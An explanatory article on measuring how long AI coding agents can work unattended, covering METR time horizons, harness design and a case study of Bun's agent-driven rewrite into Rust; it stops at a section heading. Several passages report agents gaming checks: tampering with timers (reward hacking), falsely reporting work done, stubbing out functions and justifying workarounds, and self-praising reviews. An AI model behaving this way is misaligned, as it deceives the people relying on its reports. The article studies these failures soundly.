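# How far AI models can carry out multi-hour tasks on their own, and what users' reports show

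## What counts as a multi-hour task, and how one is handed to an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as a command line, until it stops or someone stops it. Software developers were the first to use such agents on a large scale, and some of them now hand over jobs that would take a person many hours or several days. A common way to do this is to write a design document that specifies what to build and how, start the agent on it, and come back later to inspect the result. People disagree about how well this works. The evidence includes timed tests, companies' usage records, surveys, experiments and many informal accounts by people who ran the agents.

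Nearly all of this evidence is reported in hours, but the hours don't always measure the same thing. "The agent worked for eight hours" could mean several things, each of which can be true without the others: a person would have needed eight hours for the job, the program ran for eight hours by the clock, nobody intervened for eight hours, or four agents ran side by side for two hours each.

### Five ways to count the hours

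Human-equivalent time is how long a skilled person would need for a task, regardless of how fast the agent works. The research organisation METR (2026) uses this unit for its "time horizon", the length of task at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. In a note on the method's limits, a METR researcher warns against reading the horizon as the time an AI can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so an eight-hour task may take an agent only an hour or two.

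The skilled person METR has in mind has little prior context, like a new hire or a freelance contractor. A developer who has maintained the same program for years might need a fraction of the time. The parts of the task must also depend on one another. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split them. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Converting several hundred files to a new format may be closer to the maths problems, even if it sounds like weeks of work.

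Run time is how long the agent works by the clock. It depends on the speed of the model and the machines, but it can also be long because the agent is stuck. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, point out that an agent that takes 50 actions on a simple task because it keeps failing at the same part is failing at a short task. They measure a task's length by the smallest number of useful actions that would finish it. By their count, finding and buying a pair of headphones under $200 takes eight actions, however many the agent uses.

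The unattended stretch is the time an agent works between two human inputs. The AI company Anthropic measures nearly the same thing for its coding agent, Claude Code, and calls it turn duration. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a turn runs from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* likewise defines a turn as an unbroken series of actions with human input at either end. Anthropic calls turn duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy, since a faster model shortens the turn and a more ambitious task lengthens it, and cautions against comparing it directly with METR's hours. Because a question to the user also ends the turn, an agent will have longer turns if it guesses instead of asking.

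Agent-hours are the combined run time of all the agents, so ten agents that each run for one hour make ten agent-hours. The figure is useful mainly as a rough guide to cost.

The last hours to count are the human's own, spent writing the document, answering questions, stepping in and reviewing the output. METR's researcher argues that estimating research speed-up from time horizons requires measuring the time people spend prompting, waiting, checking output and writing code by hand. That takes much richer data, such as screen recordings.

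An invented example shows how much the five can differ. A developer spends 3 hours writing a design document and starts one agent, which runs for 6 hours. After 2 hours the developer checks on it, finds that it has chosen the wrong kind of database, and corrects it in a single message. The agent works for the other 4 hours without interruption. Review takes 2 hours. A skilled person would have needed 20 hours to do the job by hand.

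| Measure | Hours | A true sentence about the job |
|---|---|---|
| Human-equivalent time | 20 | "The agent did a 20-hour job." |
| Run time | 6 | "The agent ran for 6 hours." |
| Longest unattended stretch | 4 | "The agent worked alone for 4 hours." |
| Agent-hours (one agent) | 6 | "The job took 6 agent-hours." |
| Human hours | 5 | "The job took 5 hours of my time." |

If three agents had worked in parallel for the last 4 hours, the total would have been 2 + (3 × 4) = 14 agent-hours, with every other row unchanged. The claimed speedup also depends on which hours are compared. The estimated 20 hours to do the job by hand is four times the 5 hours of labour the developer put in, but less than twice the 11 hours from blank page to finished review. Both comparisons rely on the 20-hour figure, which is the least certain in the table because nobody did the job by hand.

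### What happens during the run

A language model only takes in and produces text, so it relies on the software around it, called the harness, to open files and run programs. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the agent's permissions, and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This can happen hundreds of times in one turn.

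The turn ends when the model sends the user a message and stops requesting tools. This message usually reports that the work is complete, but the basic loop doesn't check whether it is. The harness therefore handles a false completion, a claim that a task is finished when parts are missing or broken, the same way as a true one.

The harness also controls how much the agent may do without permission. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes settings that range from the user confirming every action, to the harness automatically approving low-risk edits, to the agent running with no approvals at all. If the user must confirm every action, even a very capable model can't work unattended for long. AI Engineer's *Codex, Behind the Harness* (2026), based on a talk by Dominik Kundel, adds that the harness carries state from one interaction to the next. Users' reports about a model are therefore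 nearly always about the model and its harness together.

An agent has to carry state forward because its context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, is limited. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and both the prompt and the reply have to fit. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about coding agents, noted in March that windows generally hold at most around a million tokens and that benchmarks often show better results below 200,000. Every tool output lengthens the prompt, so a run of several hours can easily exceed the window. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) explains that if nobody has planned for this, the session either ends or begins to lose its oldest content without notice.

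The usual remedy is compaction, which *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes as follows. The harness counts tokens and, typically when the context window is 90 to 95% full, asks the model to summarize the work so far. It then discards the conversation and starts a new context with the summary and an instruction to continue. Some harnesses do this earlier because models tend to perform worse as the window fills, a problem *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) calls context rot. Anthropic's developer documentation describes two companion methods. The harness can delete old tool outputs that the agent could fetch again, keeping only a record of the call, and the agent can write notes to files and reread them later.

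A more drastic option is to close the session and start a new agent with an empty window and a handoff file that records the state of the work and the next steps. An Anthropic engineering post on long-running applications describes using this approach with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up work prematurely as it approached what it treated as its limit. Compaction alone did not fix the problem. Its successor, Opus 4.5, largely stopped doing this, so the post's author dropped the fresh sessions and went back to compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes the general point that a harness encodes assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated.

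Subagents also save space in the main agent's context window by dividing the work. The main agent gives part of the job to a subagent, which has its own window. The subagent may read fifty files and send back one paragraph. *Slipstream* (2026) explains that the main agent's context grows by the short result instead of by everything the subagent read. But the main agent is then working from a report it has not checked.

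### From design document to acceptance

Handing a task to an agent begins with a design document, and whoever writes it has to decide how much to specify. In Anthropic's harness, the agent that wrote specifications was told to cover only the product and the broad technical design, because the engineer worried that a wrong detail set early would affect everything built on it. The drawback of leaving details out is that the agent will then decide them.

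The *Agentic Engineering Guide* by the software company Software Mansion, last revised in July 2026, lists other things to decide before a repeated or unattended run, including what the agent may change, where it records progress, what will check the result, exactly what evidence should make it stop, how much it may spend, and what it should do when stuck. The guide advises against letting the agent change files unattended while the check and the stopping condition are still vague.

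Next the agent turns the document into a plan, usually an ordered list of smaller tasks. Codex has a built-in tool for keeping this list up to date. In the first version of Anthropic's harness, one agent wrote the code and another judged it. Before each piece of work, the two had to agree on what would count as "done" and how to test it. A user who reads the plan before work starts can catch a misunderstanding while it is still easy to fix.

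While carrying out the task, the agent writes code, runs it, reads the errors and revises the code, saving its progress in files. The user may leave it alone or intervene to correct, redirect or stop the work.

Automatic checks run during the task and again at the end. The main one is a test suite, a set of tests that check whether a program behaves as required. It can catch faults only in the behaviour it covers, and often the agent has written the tests itself. Software Mansion warns that many models write tests that catch only the exact fault they were just reasoning about. Anthropic's engineer found that agents tend to praise their own work, so asking them to grade it helps little. A separate judging agent was easier to make strict, though early versions identified real faults, explained them away and approved the work.

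Human review means reading the changes, using the program and checking it against the document's requirements. Acceptance is the decision to rely on the result, for example by merging the code into the main version of a product. Software Mansion ties the amount of review to how easily mistakes can be detected automatically. An agent may repair a failing test unattended, within a fixed budget, but it should return an open-ended new feature as a draft for a person to judge. When someone reports that an agent "finished", they may mean that it sent its last message or that they accepted the result, which can happen days later.

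### Why length makes the work harder

Long jobs differ from short ones in more than duration, partly because errors carry forward. Wang and colleagues note that a small error rate per step compounds when each step depends on the one before. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the job needs all of them, ten steps succeed together about 90% of the time, a hundred about 37%, and five hundred less than 1%. These figures are too pessimistic for mistakes that a test exposes, because the agent can go back and fix them, but are closer to the truth for undetected mistakes that the agent keeps building on. Some mistakes also can't be fixed. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes a database backup before it has finished moving the data.

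An agent can also lose track of early decisions when its history is summarized. *KVMem* (2026) argues that a summary has to select what matters before anyone knows what later steps will need. Two different histories can also produce the same summary, so the agent can't tell from it which one happened. Salle and colleagues observe that the agent can recover its progress by rereading its own files, whereas a rule such as "leave this folder alone" may exist only in the conversation. If one summary omits the rule, the next summary, written from the first, can't restore it. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) notes that a summary can mix the model's own plans with facts it established by running something, without marking which is which, so an early guess may later read like a finding.

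The document can also leave questions open. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* calls an instruction underspecified if it leaves out what the agent has to know to be sure of the right action, such as which object to change or how far to go. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks a database agent to "show churned users", meaning customers who have left. The agent counts everyone who has not logged in for 30 days, though the organisation defines the term differently. The query runs and the table looks fine. *LHAW* (2026), a set of long tasks with information deliberately removed, has separate labels for starting critical work before asking about the gaps and for proceeding on assumptions without trying to confirm them.

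In a short exchange, the user can see that the agent used the wrong table and say so, but in a long run the agent may have built six hours of work on it by the time the user notices. The developer in the invented example caught the wrong database after 2 hours only because they checked on the agent. Without that check, the unattended stretch would have been 6 hours instead of 4, and the program would have been worse.

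## Tests on tasks with known human completion times

The 20 hours in the invented example was a guess. METR's tests reduce this guesswork as far as possible by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, then having agents attempt the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the results as one figure per model, the 50% time horizon.

METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that draws on reporting by The Information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of tasks that models can complete has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In the same update, models did worse than people on work that calls for judgment. The work-week figure is easy to misread without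 knowing how METR calculates it.

### Timing the people and running the agents

METR draws most of its tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has clear instructions and a result that a program can score.

For most tasks, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience to do the work as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If one person needs 2 hours and another 8, the geometric mean is 4 hours and the ordinary average is 5. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

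Next, METR puts the model in a harness and tries it on a small practice set to find and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. The agent then attempts each task in the main set six times independently, within a limit on tokens and time. A program scores each run, and reviewers look for cheating before they accept the scores. The process takes at least one or two weeks.

The harness, the software that runs a model through the tasks, can change the result. In January 2026, METR moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, a framework built by the UK AI Security Institute, and ran five models on the same tasks in both. The estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The uncertainty in each estimate was larger than these shifts, but o3 and one other model solved significantly more tasks in the old setup.

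### From success rates to a horizon

Each task now has a human time and a success rate, and METR fits a logistic curve through them:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · (log2 H − log2 t)))

Here t is the human-equivalent time of a task, H is the model's 50% horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the two logarithms cancel and the formula gives a 50% chance of success. The logarithms are to base 2, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by exp(−b).

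The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Setting P to 0.8 requires exp(−b · (log2 H − log2 t)) to equal 0.25, so b · (log2 H − log2 t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. Solving for t gives:

80% horizon = H · 2^(−1.386/b)

A steep curve (large b) puts the two horizons close together, and a shallow curve puts them far apart.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays the original figures from METR's report on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They put the model's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. The first is about 5.5 times the second, or 2.45 doublings, so the slope b is 1.386 / 2.45, or about 0.57. With that slope, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 43%. A task twice as long as the 50% horizon has a success rate of about 36%, so success declines gradually beyond the horizon.

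Extending the curve to a 99% success rate would put GPT-5's horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% success does not address reliability, and that a model said to have outgrown METR's tasks would still fail many of them at an 80% or 95% standard. METR points out that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar and expects the same of higher thresholds, which is a reason to trust the rate of growth. But Marcus is right that the 50% figure is the wrong one for someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a 2-hour job today.

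### What the gap between 50% and 80% suggests

A simpler model assumes that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal error in each hour's worth of work. The probability of success, P, then halves each time the task length, t, increases by the agent's 50% horizon, H, so P = 2^(−t/H). Setting P to 0.8 gives t = 0.32 · H, so every agent's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. GPT-5's 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes instead of 25.

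The two models agree at 2 hours 17 minutes and differ on both sides of it:

| Human-equivalent time | GPT-5's success on the logistic curve | Success with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% | 95% |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 74% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 9% |

On the fitted curve, GPT-5 fails more of the short tasks and completes more of the long ones than a constant failure rate would predict. One explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how well they suit the agent. Suppose an agent's chance of success halves with every 10 hours of task length on half of all tasks, and with every 30 minutes on the other half. The failure rate is constant within each half, but over the whole set the 50% horizon is about 97 minutes and the 80% horizon about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.21.

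METR's run-by-run results for GPT-5 fit this explanation. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% success rate across tasks doesn't mean the model has a 50% chance on each one. Rerunning the agent after a failure helps on the tasks with mixed results but probably wastes money on the ones it always fails. Users may not know in advance which kind of task they have.

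Errors in the human times would also widen the gap. If METR has labelled some 4-hour tasks as 1-hour tasks, the agent will appear to fail at short tasks, and the fitted curve will be too shallow.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons looks even wider for some later models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimate of the 50% horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary page, gives its 80% horizon as 70 minutes. If that is right, the ratio is about 0.1 and b is about 0.41, whereas a constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon near 4 hours. A user who relied on the 12-hour figure to hand over an afternoon's work unchecked would have expected far too much of the model.

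### How models outgrew the earlier tasks

The suite that METR introduced in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1 or TH1.1, had 228 tasks, up from 170. It produced these estimates, the first four from METR's January release and the last as Lee reported it in April:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
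| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

GPT-5's horizon appears here as 3 hours 34 minutes, though METR first estimated it at 2 hours 17 minutes. After METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and revised 53, its estimate for the same model rose by 55%, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. A horizon depends on the tasks as well as the model, so it makes little sense to compare figures from different suites.

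The intervals get wider down the table because the suite was running out of tasks that the models couldn't do. To locate the point where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of it. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person 8 hours or more, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Lee quotes METR's David Rein on the result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR had also timed people on only 5 of those 31 long tasks, and the times for the other 26 were estimates.

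With so few hard tasks left, choices in the analysis began to affect the results more. In a March 2026 note, METR (2026) described correcting a mistake in how it fitted the curve. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older ones less. The January figures in the table predate it. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

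### The update of November 2026

METR responded with a new suite, TH2. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) use METR's tests of public models as evidence on how far AI could speed up AI research and development. Their paper is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

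Astra's result of about a work week is a round number reported at second hand, and it deserves at least as much caution as the earlier estimates. The longer tasks should help METR find where the newest models start to fail. But paying several experts to spend a week each on the same task is expensive, and the human completion times for these tasks may largely be informed guesses. Newsroom America describes them as estimates.

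If a work week is 40 hours and the figure refers to 50% success, the formula puts Astra's 80% horizon at roughly 7 hours with the slope from GPT-5's figures, or 4 hours with the slope from Opus 4.6's. These are illustrations, not METR's results. They suggest that an agent that "can do a week's work" may be reliable only on much shorter tasks.

Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, reached a similar estimate by converting Anthropic's internal index of its models' capabilities into task length. This gave 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* by Ramez Naam, a writer who is sceptical of such figures. Todd's estimate isn't really independent confirmation, since the conversion relies on how earlier models did on METR's tasks.

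A doubling time of 3.6 months means the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. The figure METR published in March 2025 was about seven months, for models released between 2019 and 2025, although Newsroom America says the original plot showed a doubling every four months. TH1.1 then gave 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The new figure, roughly 110 days, falls between those two. This is not evidence of a speed-up or a slowdown, because METR changed the tasks as well as the models, and the earlier figures moved by weeks depending on the trend line's start date.

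### When agents cheat on the test

A program scores the tasks, so an agent can sometimes pass without doing the work. For example, an agent asked to make a program run faster might alter the timer. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review each flagged run and decide whether to change its score. METR has also rewritten or removed tasks that made reward hacking too easy.

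How to score a run in which the model cheated depends partly on what the time horizon is used for. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. The estimate is lower when cheating runs count as failures and higher when they count as successes. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to more than 16 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. The two higher figures are also well above 16 hours, the point at which METR's warning about the old suite began.

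Someone who wants a job done has reason to prefer the lowest figure, which counts cheating as failure. An agent that tampers with the timer, for example, leaves the program as slow as it was but reports that it is faster. The lowest figure can understate what the model is able to do, because an agent may cheat on a task it could have solved honestly. That matters more to a researcher worried about the model's abilities than to a developer who comes back after six hours to a false report that the work is finished.

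### How wrong the human times could be

METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of its tasks and runs and recalculating the horizon each time. The intervals show how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the suite. In its January note on the method's limits, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes on the older suite, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The note's author wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more reliable, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models.

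This procedure treats the human time for each task as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, dropped that assumption in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted nine days after METR's update. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by 14%. The larger danger is that METR's times are all too high or all too low. If they were off by as much as individual people differ from one another, every horizon would move up or down by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon estimated at a 40-hour work week could really be 17 or 92 hours.

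METR's human completion times may be too short or too long. METR averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out people who spent hours on a task and failed. When ErnestScribbler took the failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28 to 47%. But METR thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert would need, because the people it hires start each task without prior context. The size of this second error depends on whose time the agent is supposed to save.

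Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes a more basic criticism, that METR bases its results on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR does report that most of the people it hired had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. That goes too far if he means the tests carry no information at all. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of his analysis, because an error that affects every model equally doesn't change the growth rate. But he could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which might change the rate.

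Another source of error is METR's assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed that assumption using results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks hardly got harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but outside that range difficulty rose almost as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

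This matters for the 80% figures too. GPT-5's 25 minutes is in the flat stretch, where a small change in the success rate can change the horizon a lot, so little can be concluded from a difference between, say, 20 and 25 minutes.

### Tasks that need judgment

None of these corrections changes the kind of task being tested. METR's November update also covered work that a program can't easily score. In one exercise, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another exercise, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

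Models may do better at coding than at open-ended tasks because of how developers train them. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on many problems and training favours the attempts that succeed. This works best when a computer can check the answer immediately. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and he welcomed METR's move towards testing models on such tasks.

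Two exercises are weak evidence for a general claim about judgment. Designing an evaluation that METR's own specialists would want to use is also hard, and we can't tell from the lack of useful designs how close the best one came. Even so, the result is directly relevant to delegated work. The person who writes a design document has usually decided what is worth building and what would count as a good result. METR's long coding tasks start after someone has made those decisions, while its evaluation-design exercise leaves some of them to the model.

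### What the money buys

Agents also have trouble with tasks that have no natural finish, where the question is how much more a larger budget will improve the result. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's attempt to measure this with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent produce the same improvement. The agent produces more improvement than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

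METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two leading contributors and used an AI model's estimates as well. It estimated that a further 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work (roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour), most of it spent on ideas that failed.

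Six models then tried to improve on an already fast version, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 achieved a speed-up of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, which would pay for 22 hours of human work at METR's rate. METR stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, and this is a single problem that many capable people had already worked on. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many weren't very original.

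### What the timed tasks leave out

Kwa and colleagues listed several ways their original tasks differ from ordinary work, a list Witkin quotes at length. A program can score every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be and how much they depend on taste. No task involves cooperating or competing with other agents. Few require care with a limited resource, and very few penalize a mistake. In most, an agent can break something, notice and try again, whereas an agent with access to a company's live customer database may not get a second attempt.

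Ordinary jobs also depend on other people. Lee notes that it may be unclear at first what needs doing, that goals can change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether the finished work is good. METR's tasks deliberately avoid these problems, because a task with disputed goals would be unfair to both the people and the agents. Much software work also takes place inside a large existing program, where the maintainers know a history and conventions that are mostly unwritten. METR doesn't give this knowledge to the people or the agents it tests.

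METR has some evidence on how much these omissions matter. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original suite. In later work, their results dropped substantially when METR judged the whole piece of work instead of using automatic scores. This suggests a good deal of output passes the tests but would not be accepted by a reviewer. Companies' records of real use may show a larger gap. Naam argues from them that horizons at work are far shorter than METR's, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents succeeded on 35% of internal research tasks of four to eight hours in October.

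A good design document can make a real job more like one of METR's tasks by stating the goal, supplying some of the missing background and, ideally, specifying an automated check. If a thorough test suite already exists, the job is even more similar, and METR's time horizons are a better guide to how a model will perform. They are a poor guide when the document is vague or when the only real test is whether the people who asked for the software like using it.

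## One case in detail: the rewrite of Bun from Zig to Rust

METR can time people on tasks that take a few hours, but nobody does this for jobs that might take years. In May 2026, AI agents directed by one engineer took 11 days to translate Bun, a large program, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun runs JavaScript outside the browser, bundles code, installs packages and runs tests. It has more than 22 million downloads a month, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is built on it.

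The engineer was Jarred Sumner, who created Bun. His report of 8 July, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), opens by disclosing that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he works there, and that he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for much of the rewrite. So he was describing his employer's product about a month after it launched.

Sumner wanted to leave Zig because of memory bugs. JavaScript frees memory automatically, while Zig leaves that to the programmer, and Bun has to handle memory managed in both ways. When its developers got this wrong, Bun leaked memory or crashed, for example because it freed the same memory twice or used memory it had already freed. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes, and Rust runs cleanup code automatically when a value goes out of scope.

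Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner thought a rewrite by hand would take a small team a year, with no new features or fixes in the meantime, so he had planned to enforce stricter coding rules instead. He set aside a week to try the rewrite with the new model and didn't expect it to work. Within a few days a large share of Bun's tests passed, and he decided to go ahead with the rewrite.

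He had the agents translate everything at once, because a gradual rewrite would have needed temporary code to join the old and new parts. He also wanted the Rust to look as much like the original Zig as possible, with improvements left for later, so the agents had few design decisions to make. They could look at the Zig version to find out what a piece of code should do.

### Three hours of preparation

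Before any translation began, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to turn the patterns in Bun's Zig code into Rust. Claude wrote the conclusions into a porting guide. In the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter issue *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely describes the guide as a 600-line file and quotes some of its rules. One rule banned Rust's standard libraries for files and networking, because Bun handles those itself.

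The guide wasn't enough to determine how long each piece of memory had to stay valid. Rust's compiler often needs this information, called a lifetime, but the Zig code didn't record it. Sumner therefore had agents read every field of every data structure, trace how the program used it and propose a lifetime for the difficult ones. Two other agents challenged each proposal, and the results went into a table for later agents to consult. After another round of review to find conflicts between the table and the guide, Sumner read both himself.

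He then tried the process on three files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two reviewed it against the Zig original and the two documents, and a fourth applied their corrections. He started on all 1,448 files only after this trial.

Sumner ran the job through about 50 "dynamic workflows" in Claude Code. A workflow is a program that hands pieces of work to agents and passes the results to other agents. He used separate workflows to translate the files, fix compiler errors and get the tests to pass, among other things. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

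### Two reviewers for every author

Sumner calls the checking step adversarial review. The reviewing agent has its own context window and sees the changed code but none of the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. It is told to assume that the code is wrong and find out why. It doesn't write fixes, and the agent that wrote the code doesn't review it. Anthropic's engineer had split the work similarly after finding that agents praise their own output.

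One of Sumner's examples involves a pipe, a channel between Bun and another program. The new code called a C library to close the pipe. The library finishes closing a pipe slightly after the call, but Rust would have freed the pipe's memory immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it a second time. Sumner had left Zig to avoid this kind of bug, but the code compiled because Rust's compiler can't check what a C library does with memory. A reviewer caught the bug before the merge.

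Sumner doesn't report what share of faults the reviewers caught. All the reviewers were copies of Claude, so they probably overlooked many of the same faults, and a second reviewer probably helped less than an independent one would have. If two independent reviewers each missed one fault in five, for example, both would miss only one in 25.

### Correcting the process instead of the code

The full run went wrong after about two minutes because the agents were undoing each other's work. They shared one working folder under Git, a system that records versions of a program. One agent used a Git command that sets aside unsaved changes, another brought changes back, and then an agent ran a command that discards unsaved work.

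Sumner couldn't give every agent its own copy of the project because the disk would have filled up. Instead, he had Claude edit the workflow so that agents could use Git only to save specific files and couldn't run slow commands such as the compiler. That worked but was too slow, so he split the job across four copies of the project with 16 agents in each.

When Sumner asked for all the code to compile, the agents replaced functions that had compiler errors with stubs, which compile but don't do the functions' work. They also wrote long comments justifying their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. He says the agents stopped doing both within a few hours of that change.

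In each case Sumner changed the instructions and let the agents redo the work. With 64 agents following the same instructions, a bad instruction can produce the same fault in hundreds of files, and repairing one file by hand doesn't fix the others. But someone has to notice the pattern first, and Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output for problems like these.

Instructions weren't always enough. Some of Bun's tests write gigabytes to disk or start around 10,000 processes, so Sumner used the operating system to cap their memory and processor time. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

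### From 16,000 errors to a merge

By Gergely's timings, the agents wrote the Rust code in about two days, but none of it worked yet. The Zig version was compiled as a single unit, and Sumner wanted the Rust version split into about 100 units, which Rust calls crates, so that it would compile faster. But many of the crates depended on each other in circles. After agents moved code to break the circles, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors.

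The workflow saved the errors to files, grouped them by crate and divided them among the 64 agents. After about 12 hours, the agents could start getting Bun to run. At first it crashed on startup. They then worked through Bun's test suite, first on Sumner's machine and then on the six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports. Two days after the first of these wider runs, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23.

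The test suite is written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so it could test the Rust version without changes. It makes 1,386,826 checks on Linux, 1,259,953 on macOS and 1,007,544 on Windows. Sumner reports that no tests were skipped or deleted, and he checked himself that they were running. This matters because an agent told to make tests pass can do it by disabling them. On 14 May, with all tests passing on all six platforms, he merged just over a million lines of new code.

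The work up to the merge would have cost about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges its customers. Gergely points out that Anthropic's own cost was lower because those prices include a profit. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic employees don't have to pay for their tokens. The $165,000 excludes Sumner's time and all work after the merge, including 11 rounds of automated security review.

### Code that passed the tests and was still wrong

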